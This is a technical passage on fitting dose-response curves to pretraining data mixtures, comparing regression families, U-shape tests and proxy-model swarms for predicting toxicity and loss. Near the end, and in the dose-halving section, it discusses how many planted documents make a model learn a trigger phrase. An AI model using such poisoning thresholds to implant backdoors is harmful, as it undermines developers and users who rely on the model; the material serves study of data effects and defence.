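$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta x)}}.$$

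The result is an S-curve with two constants. Its slope is $\beta p(1-p)$, so the curve is steepest at $p = 0.5$. Far from the data, the prediction approaches 0% or 100%.

This makes the logit link a natural choice for thresholds. Suppose, in an invented example similar to the biography experiments, that accuracy is 1% at a 30% share and 80% at a 40% share. An S-curve through both points has $\beta \approx 0.6$ per percentage point and predicts 17% accuracy at a 35% share. If the real curve levels off somewhere other than 0% and 100%, the formula needs two more constants, for the floor and the ceiling.

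A logit link alone can't produce a nonmonotonic curve. The slope with respect to dose is $\beta p(1-p)$, and $p(1-p)$ is always positive, so the slope has the same sign as $\beta$ at every dose. More generally, a link stretches or squeezes the vertical axis without changing which of two doses has the higher value, so if the expression on the right-hand side only rises with dose, the predicted behavior does too.

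The turn has to come from that expression. Adding a squared term gives $\alpha + \beta x + \gamma x^2$, which has three constants and turns once, at $x = -\beta/(2\gamma)$. A U-shaped curve from this model climbs toward 100% on both sides, so its predictions soon become extreme outside the tested doses.

A spline, which joins several cubic curves smoothly at points called knots, is more flexible. A natural cubic spline with $K$ knots has $K$ constants and continues as a straight line in the log-odds beyond the outermost knots. It can turn several times, but with five or six doses it may fit the noise.

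For several data sources, statisticians have a standard quadratic, the Scheffé model, which Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, apply to pretraining:

$$E(Y) = \sum_i \beta_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \beta_{ij}\, x_i x_j.$$

The model needs no separate intercept because the shares sum to one. With two sources, the curve turns between 0% and 100% only if $|\beta_{12}| > |\beta_1 - \beta_2|$, meaning that the interaction is larger in magnitude than the difference between the pure sources. The number of terms grows from 3 for two sources to 153 for 17, so Mao and Du use a penalty that sets weak terms to zero, which left 80 terms.

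### Broken lines

A broken line can turn without the symmetry of a parabola. With one break at $\psi$, the formula is

$$g(E[Y]) = \alpha + \beta x + \delta\,(x-\psi)_+,$$

where $g$ is an optional link and $(x-\psi)_+$ is zero below the break and $x - \psi$ above it. The slope is $\beta$ before the break and $\beta + \delta$ after it. The curve turns if these have opposite signs, and goes flat if $\beta + \delta = 0$. *Advances in Kth nearest-neighbour clutter removal* (2023), a spatial statistics paper that uses such models, notes that toxicologists and epidemiologists fit them to find thresholds. The line bends at a break and does not jump, but two breaks close together can imitate a jump. Beyond the data, the last segment simply continues.

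The position of the break is a fourth constant, and ordinary linear regression cannot estimate it directly. *Classification of abrupt changes along viewing profiles of scientific articles* (2020) describes the usual method, devised by the statistician Vito Muggeo:

1. Guess a position for the break.
2. Fit a linear regression that allows both a change of slope and a jump at that position.
3. Move the break by the ratio of the fitted jump to the fitted change of slope.
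4. Repeat until the jump is close to zero.

The researcher has to choose the number of breaks beforehand, or start with too many and remove those that contribute little.

It is harder to tell whether a break exists at all, because the method looks for the best position even when the true relationship is a straight line, and the best of many positions can look convincing by chance. *Change-point detection in regression models for ordered data via the max-EM algorithm* (2024) calls the exact distribution of the resulting test statistic extremely challenging to derive, and uses an approximation. The Davies test is another option, which *Large Magellanic Cloud Near-Infrared Synoptic Survey. III* (2016) applies to the relation between the brightness of pulsating stars and their periods. The test calculates the evidence for a break at many candidate positions and corrects the p-value for the search.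 A significant result means that the slope changes, but not necessarily that it changes sign, so a curve that falls and then levels off would also pass.

### Trees and Gaussian processes

Some regressions make no assumption about the overall shape of the curve. A decision tree cuts the range of doses into intervals and predicts a constant in each one. Boosting fits many small trees in sequence, each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their predictions. *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used LightGBM, a popular boosting program, as one of its two regressions for choosing pretraining mixtures.

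The sum of many trees is a step function, so it can jump or turn at any cut. There are no cuts above the highest tested dose, so the prediction stays flat there. A tree model fitted to doses of up to 20% therefore predicts the same toxicity at 21% and at 60%.

Trees also need a lot of data. Liu and colleagues trained 512 small models for 17 sources. Chen and colleagues found in *Olmix* that LightGBM needed more than 118 runs for an adequate fit with 24 topics. By default, LightGBM requires at least 20 data points in every final interval, so with only 10 runs it would make no cuts and predict the average everywhere.

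A Gaussian process treats the unknown curve as random but smooth, so that results at nearby doses are closely related. In the usual version, which Chen and colleagues also tested, the correlation between the curve's values at two doses is

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\Big),$$

where $\ell$, the length scale, sets how quickly the curve can change. The other constants are the average level, the size of the curve's swings and the amount of noise. The curve can turn anywhere, and the method reports more uncertainty where data are sparse. It handles jumps badly, because a length scale short enough to follow a jump tends to make the rest of the curve wiggle.

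Far from the data, the prediction returns to the average level. If $\ell$ is 10 percentage points, the correlation with the last tested dose is 0.61 at 10 points away and 0.14 at 20 points. The return to the average can create a false turning point. When toxicity falls throughout the tested range, the average lies above the last measurements, so the prediction eventually rises at doses beyond the last tested one, even though no run has shown a rise.

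### Smoothly broken power laws

Power laws usually describe how performance changes with the size of a model or its training set. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several of them smoothly:

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Big(1+\Big(\frac{x}{d_i}\Big)^{1/f_i}\Big)^{-c_i f_i}.$$

Break $i$ lies at $d_i$, and a smaller $f_i$ makes the break sharper. With one break, the exponent is about $-c_0$ well below the break and $-(c_0+c_1)$ well above it. If $b$ and $c_0$ are positive and $c_0 + c_1$ is negative, the curve falls and then rises. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) cites double descent, in which error falls, rises and falls again, as a pattern that needs this form.

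With $n$ breaks, the law has $3n + 3$ constants. It can't fit the clean model when $c_0$ is positive, because $x^{-c_0}$ is infinite at a dose of zero. Setting $c_0$ to zero fixes this, and one break then gives a threshold with five constants. But a U-curve would have to start flat, fall and then rise, which takes two breaks and eight constants, two more than the number of doses in the 4chan experiment.

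Fits of this form also show that experiments below a threshold reveal little about it. When Caballero and colleagues trained small models to add four-digit numbers, the curve had a sharp break at about 415 training examples. They could extrapolate it accurately only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, even though each plotted point averaged more than 1,000 random seeds. In a simulation without noise, they still needed points at 415 or above. By the same logic, repeating runs at doses of up to 20% would not help a developer predict a sharp change at 30%.

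### Separate models for base behavior and removability

The regression families above model the final behavior directly. A two-part model predicts the base model's toxicity and the fraction that remains after post-training, then multiplies the two. Each part may move in only one direction, so each can be simple. Measuring the base scores requires no extra pretraining, because researchers can test the same models before post-training them.

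The choice of formula for each part still matters. Suppose that both are S-curves from a logit link, with base toxicity $b$ rising at rate $\beta$ and the surviving fraction $s$ falling at rate $h$. The relative slope of their product $T$ is

$$\frac{T'}{T} = \beta(1-b) - h(1-s).$$

As the dose increases, the first term shrinks and the second grows. The product can therefore rise and then fall, but it can never fall and then rise, as the curve in the 4chan experiment does. The product can form that U only if the surviving fraction stops falling at a floor above zero. A workable version has two constants for base toxicity and three for the surviving fraction (its starting level, its rate of decline and its floor).

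| Family | Can it turn? | Can it jump? | Constants for one dose | Beyond the tested doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit link, linear | no | yes, as a steep S | 2 | approaches 0% or 100% |
| Logit link, quadratic | once | yes, but symmetrically | 3 | approaches 0% or 100% |
| Broken line, one break | once | no, it bends | 4 | continues its last slope |
| Boosted trees | yes | yes | no fixed number | flat |
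| Gaussian process | yes | poorly | 4 | returns to the average |
| Broken power law, one break | once | yes | 6 | continues its last power law |
| Two-part model | yes | if either part can | about 5 | depends on both parts |

### A worked example with five doses

The ToxiGen scores after DPO show that five data points give little basis for choosing between curves. At doses of 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, toxicity was 38.86, 33.91, 27.45, 26.88 and 29.34. The table compares several least-squares fits to these scores, with the logit fits made on the log-odds scale. The error is the root-mean-square difference between the fitted and measured scores, in points of toxicity.

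| Fit | Constants | Error | Lowest point | Prediction at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 2.62 | none | 23.5 |
| Logit link, linear | 2 | 2.53 | none | 24.1 |
| Single exponential | 3 | 1.48 | none | 27.4 |
| Logit link, quadratic | 3 | 0.94 | 14.4% | 33.7 |
| Line that falls, then stays flat | 3 | 0.84 | none | 28.0 |
| Best curve that never rises | 3 levels | 0.81 | none | 27.9 or less |
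| Broken line | 4 | 0.28 | 12.0% | 31.8 |
| Two-part model | 3, plus 2 for base toxicity | 0.13 | 11.3% | 31.1 |

Adding a logit link to a straight line hardly helps, because the fitted curve still falls at every dose. The single exponential fits better, but its errors are systematic because the measured scores fall faster than it can and then stop falling. It predicts 29.3 at the 10% dose, where the measured score was 27.45, and 27.6 at the 20% dose, where the measured score was 29.34.

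The best-fitting curve that never rises passes through the first two scores exactly and then stays at 27.89, the average of the last three. Its error is 0.81, slightly below that of the quadratic on the logit scale. A line that falls until the 10% dose and then stays flat fits almost as well, with the same number of constants as the quadratic. The five scores are therefore evidence against the exponential form, but they don't show whether the curve really turns or only levels off.

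The two best fits in the table are curves that turn. However, fitting a broken line with four constants to five points leaves only one degree of freedom, so a small error is expected.

Li and colleagues give exact base scores only for the 0% and 10% doses, so base toxicity at the other doses is estimated from a straight line through those two scores on the logit scale. Dividing the scores after DPO by these base values gives surviving fractions of 94%, 75%, 55%, 50% and 51%. The two-part fit, a straight fall to a floor of about 50.5%, matches these fractions almost perfectly. This agrees with the earlier estimate that a more toxic base model could account for the upturn, but it relies on the same kind of extrapolation. The shape was also chosen after seeing the data, which makes a close fit easy to get.

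Results at a 25% dose would help more than another formula. At that dose, the curves that level off predict scores of about 27 to 28, while the curves that turn predict 31 to 34. Li and colleagues have already pretrained models at 25%, so they would only need to run DPO on them and score the results.

### The other three series

The rise between 15% and 20% also appears on RealToxicityPrompts and after SFT:

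| Series | Rise from 15% to 20% | Error: exponential | Error: best never-rising curve | Error: logit quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, ToxiGen | 2.46 | 1.48 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| DPO, RealToxicityPrompts | 2.78 | 1.53 | 1.05 | 0.73 |
| SFT, ToxiGen | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| SFT, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

In three of the four series, the quadratic fits better than any curve that never rises. This favors a turn, but the series are not independent, because all four share pretrained models and the two sets of prompts also share post-trained models.

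Whether the DPO rise is strong evidence against a plateau depends on the variation between seeds, which is unpublished. Suppose that each score averages two runs and that true toxicity on ToxiGen is the same at 10%, 15% and 20%. The last three scores would then differ by at least this much about 4% of the time if individual runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, and about 44% of the time if the standard deviation is 2 points.

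### Testing for a turn

Researchers often fit a quadratic and report a U if the squared term is significant and the lowest point lies within the data. Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, show that this is too weak, because a curve that falls and levels off can also satisfy both conditions. They require the slope to be significantly negative at the lowest dose and significantly positive at the highest. They check each condition with a one-sided t-test, and the larger p-value decides the result. Equivalently, for a test at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the lowest point must lie within the range of tested doses. The method also works with a logit link, but is then only approximate in small samples.

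The test narrowly fails when applied to an ordinary quadratic fitted to the five ToxiGen scores after DPO. The fitted slope is −1.70 points per percentage point at the 0% dose and +0.66 at the 20% dose. The fall is significant, but the rise has a p-value of 0.08. The 90% interval for the lowest point runs from 11.9% to 25.6%, past the highest dose in the series.

The same test on RealToxicityPrompts gives a p-value of 0.009, which looks much stronger, but the test assumes that the true curve is a parabola. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, argues that this assumption is unjustified and that quadratic tests can find a U in a curve such as $y = \log x$, which never turns. Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, explains that this happens because a quadratic cannot plateau. Once it has followed a steep change and begun to level off, it has to bend back, whatever the data there look like.

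The objection matters for the DPO scores on RealToxicityPrompts. Suppose the last three had all equaled their average, 14.06, so that toxicity fell steeply and then stayed flat. A quadratic fitted to these altered scores has its lowest point at 15.1%. The Lind and Mehlum test gives a p-value of 0.051, so the scores would almost count as a significant U even though they never rise.

Simonsohn proposes fitting two separate straight lines, one to the low doses and one to the high doses. The data support a turn if the lines have slopes of opposite sign and both slopes are significant. The lines don't have to describe the true curve, since each only estimates an average slope over its range. *twolines*, a function in the programming language R, carries out the current version:

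1. Fit a smooth curve and find its highest or lowest point away from the ends of the range.
2. Starting from there, choose a breakpoint that gives more data to the line with the weaker evidence. Simonsohn calls this the "Robin Hood" procedure.
3. Fit both lines in a single regression and test each slope.

The two lines must not be forced to meet at the breakpoint. Forcing them to meet makes the slope on one side depend on data from the other, which can greatly increase false positives. The standard errors should also allow the noise to differ between doses. In one example a reader sent to Simonsohn, the original version of the test found a false U about 20% of the time because the noise was greater on one side.

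Five averaged scores are too few for this test. With the breakpoint between 10% and 15%, only two scores lie to its right, and a line fits any two points exactly, leaving no residuals from which to estimate the noise. If we use the noise estimated from the left side instead, the rise on ToxiGen has a p-value of about 0.22. The individual runs would give a better estimate of the noise, but with only two doses on the right, they would still reveal little about the shape of the curve there.

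*Non-Parametric Testing of U-Shaped Relationships* (Kostyshak, 2017) presents a test that uses neither parabolas nor straight lines. It measures how much a flexible curve must be smoothed before it has at most one valley and no peaks. If it needs a lot of smoothing, the data are probably not U-shaped. However, a curve that only falls also has at most one valley and no peaks, so the test can provide evidence against a U shape but cannot by itself distinguish a turn from a plateau.

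### Choosing doses and repeating runs

The best doses to test depend on the shape a researcher expects. Mao and Du searched for the set of mixtures that would make predictions from linear and quadratic models as precise as possible on average. Most of the shares in the resulting set were zero, and the rest clustered around 50% and 100%. In simulations, this design needed about a quarter fewer runs than an existing set of 512 random mixtures to rank mixtures equally well.

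The simulations used a quadratic as the true surface, so they could not show what the design would miss. With two sources, the design would test only 0%, 50% and 100%. A quadratic can fit any three such points exactly, so the data could not show that the quadratic was wrong. A turn at 10% or a jump between 30% and 40% would fall between the tested points.

Researchers need several doses on each side of the suspected minimum, including some far from it, to establish that the curve turns. Kostyshak notes that comparisons between neighboring groups have little power near a turning point, where the curve is almost flat, so comparing 10% with 15% is a poor use of many runs. If $n$ runs are split equally between two doses that are $D$ percentage points apart, the standard error of the slope between them is $2\sigma/(D\sqrt{n})$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. Doubling the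 distance improves precision as much as quadrupling the number of runs, as long as the curve keeps rising at the same rate.

A larger version of the 4chan experiment could use four seeds at each of the six doses from 0% to 25%, for 24 runs. The published results suggest a breakpoint of about 12.5%, and fixing it in advance would avoid choosing it from the test data. The slope above the breakpoint would have a standard error of $0.07\sigma$ per percentage point, compared with $0.2\sigma$ for two runs each at 15% and 20%. If toxicity on ToxiGen kept rising at the measured rate of 0.49 points per percentage point, the estimated slope would be about 7 standard errors from zero with $\sigma = 1$ and 3.5 with $\sigma = 2$. If each run used as much compute as in the original experiment, all 24 would take at most about 4,600 chip-hours.

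The repeats have to be new pretraining runs, because generating more text from the same model doesn't capture the variation between runs. Researchers should also publish the result of every run and the base model's score, so that others can fit a two-part model without extrapolating.

Choosing doses one at a time can save runs, but a method designed to find the best mixture may leave the shape of the dose-response curve unclear. *Data Mixture Optimization* (2025) fits a Gaussian process after each run and picks the next run by its expected improvement relative to its cost. Such a search tends to skip doses with worse predicted results, yet those doses are needed to show that the curve rises again.

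For a threshold, it makes more sense to halve the gap repeatedly. If a behavior is absent at a 30% share and present at 40%, the next run should be at 35%, and three runs would narrow the gap from 10 points to 1.25. For document counts spanning a wide range, the midpoint should be on a logarithmic scale. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 planted documents failed and 250 worked, so the next run would use about 158.

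Noise can send this search in the wrong direction, so each dose near the threshold needs several seeds. Some of those runs may show the behavior while others don't, and their average would then match none of the models. Plotting each run separately would show whether the models all acquire the behavior to an intermediate degree at that dose or only some of them acquire it.

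## How regression families perform on real mixture experiments

Developers who choose among many data sources often train a swarm, a set of small proxy models each trained on a different mixture, and fit a regression to the results. They then train the large model on the mixture that the regression predicts will perform best. Swarms contain far more runs than any dose sweep for toxicity, so they are the best available tests of the regression families. But nearly all of these regressions predict loss or something close to it. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* notes that performance in this field usually means loss on held-out text.

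### Trees against a straight line

Boosted trees became a popular choice for this task after *RegMix*, in which Liu and colleagues trained 512 proxy models with 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens each. Each mixture randomly combined 17 sources from the Pile, a public collection of text. Liu and colleagues compared LightGBM, a boosted-tree method, with a linear regression that penalizes large coefficients. Both predicted the loss on one of the 17 sources, a set of general web pages called Pile-CC.

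The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses on new mixtures, where 100 means the regression put them in the right order. All the regressions were fitted to the smallest models, and the one for the 100 web domains used 1,000 of these models.

| Models tested | Sources | Linear | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million parameters | 17 | 90.08 | 98.45 |
| 60 million | 17 | 89.26 | 98.64 |
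| 1 billion, trained 25 times as long | 17 | 88.01 | 97.12 |
| 1 million, no Pile-CC in training | 16 | 83.00 | 95.47 |
| 1 million | 100 web domains | 90.33 | 99.53 |
| 60 million | 100 web domains | 88.64 | 98.80 |

The row without Pile-CC is the hardest test, because no source in the mixture matches the target. In the other rows with Pile sources, much of the rank correlation probably comes from the share of Pile-CC, since training on more Pile-CC should lower the loss on it. A regression can get a high rank correlation by getting that direction right, without fitting the exact shape of the curve. High scores here are therefore weak evidence that a method could find a turning point.

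They also did not lead to a large gain. The mixture that LightGBM chose was 87% Pile-CC, and a model trained on it averaged 47.3 on a set of benchmarks. A model trained on Pile-CC alone averaged 46.8, and one trained on the mixture that the Pile's creators devised averaged 45.1.

Liu and colleagues also found that many short runs predicted better than a few long ones. With the same total compute, 512 proxies trained on 0.2 billion tokens each predicted better than 128 proxies trained on 0.8 billion each.

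Chen and colleagues later noticed a flaw in this comparison while working on *Olmix*. RegMix stopped adding trees to LightGBM when the error on a separate set of mixtures stopped improving, then reported performance on those same mixtures. This favors LightGBM, because linear regression has no such step. The bias is unlikely to explain a lead of 8 to 12 points, though, since early stopping sets only the number of trees. A bigger limitation is that RegMix compared LightGBM only with linear regression. LightGBM may have done better because it could fit diminishing returns, which an exponential can also do with far fewer runs.

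### Six approaches on 24 topics

Chen and colleagues ran that comparison for the Olmo 3 models. They divided web text into 24 topics and trained 128 proxy models, each with 30 million parameters, on 3 billion tokens apiece. The target was bits per byte on 52 tasks in math, code and question answering. Bits per byte measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model, adjusted for the answer's length, so it behaves much like a loss.

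They tested five regressions: the exponential formula (which they call log-linear), BiMix, AutoScale, LightGBM, and a Gaussian process. They also tested a simple search that picks the best mixture already in the swarm. They held back 10 mixtures, fitted the regressions to between 25 and 118 of the others, and correlated the predictions for the 10 with the actual results.

| Number of runs | Result |
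|---|---|
| 25 | BiMix fits best |
| 75 or more | the exponential fits best |
| 118 | the exponential reaches a correlation of 80, while LightGBM still fits poorly |

They then trained billion-parameter models on the mixtures each approach produced after 128 runs, and the exponential's mixture performed best. The exponential also came first in a second comparison, which used seven broad sources, such as code and scientific papers, instead of topics.

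This is a good result for a formula that cannot change direction, but Chen and colleagues fitted a separate exponential to each of the 52 tasks and averaged the predictions. That average is a sum of exponentials, which can change direction. On one set of held-out mixtures, the averaged predictions had a correlation of 98.3 with the results, compared with 86.6 for a single exponential fitted to the average score. The same approach makes sense for behavior, where a researcher could fit separate curves to slurs, threats and conspiracy theories and add them up, instead of fitting one curve to overall toxicity.

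The ranking of regression families is unsettled even for loss. In Dai and Zheng's comparison on 17 sources, the exponential had a larger relative error than BiMix and the additive law. Dai and Zheng predicted loss on the training sources rather than task performance, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### Why a rigid formula can win

A regression makes two kinds of error. It misses any shape that its formula cannot follow, and it mistakes some of the noise in the runs for a real pattern. Adding constants reduces the first error and increases the second. In an ordinary linear fit with $p$ constants, $K$ runs and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the second error adds an average of

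$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{K}$$

to the squared error at the fitted mixtures.

For 24 topics, the exponential has 25 constants per task. Because it isn't linear, the same arithmetic gives only a rough estimate of its added error. With 25 runs, the added error equals the noise variance, because the curve can pass through every run exactly. It falls to a third of the noise variance with 75 runs and about a fifth with 118. This is consistent with the finding that the exponential does well only with about 75 runs or more.

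BiMix did best with 25 runs despite having 48 constants per task in this setup, so the number of constants doesn't explain its performance. Its advantage probably comes from requiring every constant to be positive, which keeps it from fitting many patterns that noise could produce. The same restriction keeps it from describing a topic that harms a task, so the restriction may become a disadvantage once there are enough runs to detect such effects.

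With its default minimum of 20 runs per interval, LightGBM can divide 75 runs into at most three intervals per tree, so each tree can use at most two of the 24 topics. With 512 runs, a tree can have up to 25 intervals. Trees also approximate a smooth decline with steps, which takes more data than fitting a smooth formula. The two studies are therefore compatible. LightGBM might outperform the exponential on the 24 topics with a swarm four times as large, but neither study tests this.

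With few runs, a formula that can only decrease often predicts best even when the true curve rises slightly at the end, because the misfit adds less error than estimating another constant would. Its better predictions therefore don't show that the true curve has no turn. Detecting a small upturn in toxicity requires a direct test of the slope.

The mixture at the lowest point of a fitted curve also tends to perform worse than predicted, because minimizing the prediction favors mixtures where the regression errs on the low side. Chen and colleagues compared an exact search for the best predicted mixture with one that also penalized distance from the natural proportions of the data. The exact search found a mixture with better predicted performance, but the penalized search produced the better model.

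### How small a proxy can be

Chen and colleagues also trained small proxy models and billion-parameter models on the same mixtures. The rank correlation between the two was above 0.89 for proxies with at least 15 million parameters, but only 0.73 for proxies with 1 million. *Olmix* reports in a footnote that the "1M" model in RegMix's public code has closer to 15 million parameters, so RegMix's reliance on "1M" proxies may not contradict this result.

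The discrepancy seems to come from how each team counts. Liu and colleagues leave out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. Chen and colleagues' model sizes appear to include them. With a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens, the embeddings make up most of a tiny model. The last column uses the common estimate of 12 × layers × width²:

| Size in *Olmix* | Layers | Width | Embeddings | Other parameters |
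|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4 | 16 | 1.6 million | about 12,000 |
| 15 million | 8 | 128 | 12.8 million | about 1.6 million |
| 30 million | 4 | 256 | 25.7 million | about 3.1 million |
| 60 million | 8 | 384 | 38.5 million | about 14 million |

Excluding embeddings, the 15-million-parameter model in *Olmix* is about the size of RegMix's proxies. In these studies, about a million non-embedding parameters were enough to rank mixtures by loss, though 12,000 were too few in *Olmix*.

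This holds for easy targets, but *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) argues that researchers have validated automated methods such as RegMix only on simple general abilities, and that tiny proxy models become inaccurate when developers also optimize for math and code. A rank correlation of 90 across very different mixtures is also weak evidence that a regression can rank two similar doses near a turning point, where the true difference is small.

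### A swarm of fine-tuned models

LightGBM did well in another study with 512 runs, but at a different task. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAUSALMIX*, fine-tuned a model of half a billion parameters on 512 mixtures of five kinds of instruction data, one of which was safety data. They wanted to know how the best mixture depends on the quality and difficulty of the available examples. Their method has three steps:

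1. Predict each model's score from features of the pool of examples, such as writing style. Separately, predict its mixture from the same features.
2. Subtract both predictions from the actual values.
3. Fit a causal forest, a tree method for estimating effects, to see how the leftover differences in mixture relate to the leftover differences in score.

LightGBM was the best choice for both predictions in the first step, but neither predicts score from mixture, as a dose-response curve requires. Tang and colleagues also drew the mixtures at random, so the pool's features should carry no information about the mixture. The ideal prediction of the mixture from those features is therefore the average mixture, which makes LightGBM's better performance hard to interpret.

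The third step does relate mixtures to scores, and there the tree-based forest did only slightly better than the cubic and linear models. On a measure of how well the estimated effects explain the leftover differences, the forest scored 0.168, the cubic model 0.153 and the linear model 0.145. A deeper version of the forest scored −0.124, so the forest's settings mattered more than the choice among the three models.

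A simplified version used LightGBM to predict the average benchmark score directly from the mixture, which makes it closer to an ordinary swarm regression. When Tang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the mixture it selected, the model averaged 61.30, compared with 61.84 and 62.28 for the two versions of the full method. With the half-billion-parameter model, the simplified version scored 33.29, and the two full versions scored 33.94 and 32.81. The full method's added complexity therefore brought little clear benefit on average. The comparison doesn't include an exponential.

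### From loss to behavior

As of December 2026, no published pretraining swarm appears to have toxicity, refusals or another disposition as its target. *CAUSALMIX* comes closest, but it concerns fine-tuning, and its target is an average of ten benchmarks. Only one of them, TruthfulQA, is listed under safety, and it tests whether a model prefers true answers to common falsehoods. Tang and colleagues used ToxiGen only in a later check, which measured whether the models could classify statements, not how toxic their own text was.

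*From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicts a behavior before training, but for individual fine-tuning datasets instead of mixtures. In one test, harmless instruction data raised a model's rate of unsafe responses from 40.75% to 44.85%. The method predicted 52.10%, so it got the direction right but overestimated the increase by a factor of almost three. Finding the turning point of a dose-response curve requires more accuracy than that, because its location depends on small differences.

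The rankings from *RegMix* and *Olmix* may not carry over to behavior, partly because behavioral scores are noisier than loss. Loss averages over many tokens and changes little from run to run. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) repeated several of its runs with three random seeds, and the loss shifted by at most 0.0085. An attack success rate of 40% measured on 200 prompts has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, before counting variation between training runs.

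The TruthfulQA scores in *CAUSALMIX* show how unstable a behavior can be. The table gives results for the half-billion-parameter model with four of the eight mixing methods, after fine-tuning on 100,000 or 400,000 examples:

| Method | Knowledge, 100,000 | Knowledge, 400,000 | TruthfulQA, 100,000 | TruthfulQA, 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 27.65 | 28.39 | 14.57 | 27.78 |
| RegMix | 27.29 | 28.57 | 32.56 | 16.65 |
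| DMO | 28.86 | 27.74 | 26.19 | 41.62 |
| CausalMix, direct formula | 28.37 | 28.73 | 26.93 | 43.45 |

Knowledge scores hardly changed, while TruthfulQA scores moved by 13 to 17 points. RegMix had the highest TruthfulQA score of all eight methods with the smaller dataset and the second lowest with the larger one. Each result comes from a single run, so it isn't clear how much of this is noise rather than an effect of more training. Either way, a small experiment would have been a poor guide to the larger one.

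Noisier data favors rigid formulas, but behavioral scores may reverse direction or jump as the dose changes, which favors flexible ones. The regression family that best predicts loss could therefore easily be the wrong one for toxicity. A formula designed for the expected shape, such as the two-part model, is a more promising compromise than a general-purpose tree.

The usual swarms also sample the wrong doses. As Mao and Du point out, developers often draw mixtures at random. For the 24 topics, Chen and colleagues set any share below 5% to zero and rescaled the rest, so no run had a topic share between zero and 5%. This cutoff makes sense for deciding which topics to drop, but the swarm would miss a dose like the one in *Alignment Pretraining*, where synthetic documents about AI made up only about 1% of the tokens.

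Small proxies may also not show the behavior at all. Liu and colleagues found that even their billion-parameter models scored close to chance on MMLU and solved almost no GSM8K problems, so they did not examine how those scores relate to loss. A model with a few million parameters is unlikely to understand a harmful request well enough for its refusals to mean anything. Base toxicity is easier to measure in small models, so it is the more realistic target for a first behavioral swarm.

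### What changes between a small run and a large one

RegMix assumes that mixtures rank in the same order across model sizes and training lengths. Liu and colleagues tested this on models of up to 1 billion parameters. They estimated that testing it at 3 billion would require training 64 models on 50 billion tokens each, which exceeded their compute budget.

Zhou and colleagues found a case where the order changes because one source is scarce. They mixed WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles with $n$ = 117 million tokens, with web text and looked for the WikiText share that gave the lowest loss on held-out Wikipedia articles. In a run of $T$ tokens with WikiText share $h$, the model goes through WikiText $Th/n$ times, so a longer run at the same share repeats the articles more often.

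A model of 1.17 billion parameters trained on 3.74 billion tokens did best with 15% WikiText, or about 5 passes through it. With a sixteenth of the tokens, the best share was 100%, which is 85 percentage points too high for the longer run. The loss curve was U-shaped in the longer run, but the shorter run had too little repetition to raise the loss, since 15% WikiText meant only 0.3 passes and even 100% meant only 2.

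They solve this by shrinking the source along with the run. If a short run uses a sixteenth of the tokens and a sixteenth of the articles, it makes the same number of passes over the articles as the full run at every share. This reduced the error to 10 points for WikiText, and from 70 points to 15 for a similar collection of biomedical abstracts.

Developers can also run several training lengths and extrapolate the trend. For WikiText and the largest model, this worked about as well with two lengths and better with three or four, but the runs at each length add to the bill:

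| Training lengths used | Tokens for one pass through the lengths, relative to the full run | Error without matched repetition | Error with matched repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 85 points | 10 points |
| 2 | 19% | 9 points | 10 points |
| 3 | 44% | 5.2 points | 22 points |
| 4 | 94% | 1.4 points | 10.9 points |

Matching the repeats does not correct for differences in model size. At the full training length, the best number of passes was about 24 for a model of 30 million parameters (a WikiText share of about 75%), compared with about 5 for the two largest models (about 15%). Choosing a mixture for a large model from a swarm of the smaller ones would therefore give far too much WikiText, even if every proxy trained on the full 3.74 billion tokens. At 30 million parameters, the matched short run also did worse than the ordinary one, probably because a sixteenth of WikiText contained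 too few different articles for the model to learn from.

For unwanted text, the fix could hide an effect. Suppose a full corpus contains 1,000 documents that teach a trigger phrase. The short run would include a sixteenth of them, or about 62. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough. The short run would therefore miss a behavior that the full run would pick up, even with the same share and number of repeats, because the threshold depends on the number of documents.

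Limited capacity can also hide effects, because the share of text needed to learn a set of facts falls as models grow. Using the exponent that Gu and colleagues measured, a proxy with 30 million parameters needs a share about 57 times as large as a model with a billion. If the large model started learning some material at a share of 0.2%, the proxy would need about 11%. A swarm of proxy runs with shares of up to 5% would show no effect, and no regression fit to those runs could recover the threshold.

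Small proxy models can also exaggerate an effect. If superposition explains the benefit of toxic text, the benefit should shrink in wider models, so a real turning point at 10% in a swarm of small models might move or disappear in the full-size model. Before relying on that turning point, a developer could train models of two or three sizes at the same few doses, matching repetition across sizes where a source is scarce, and check whether the turning point moves.
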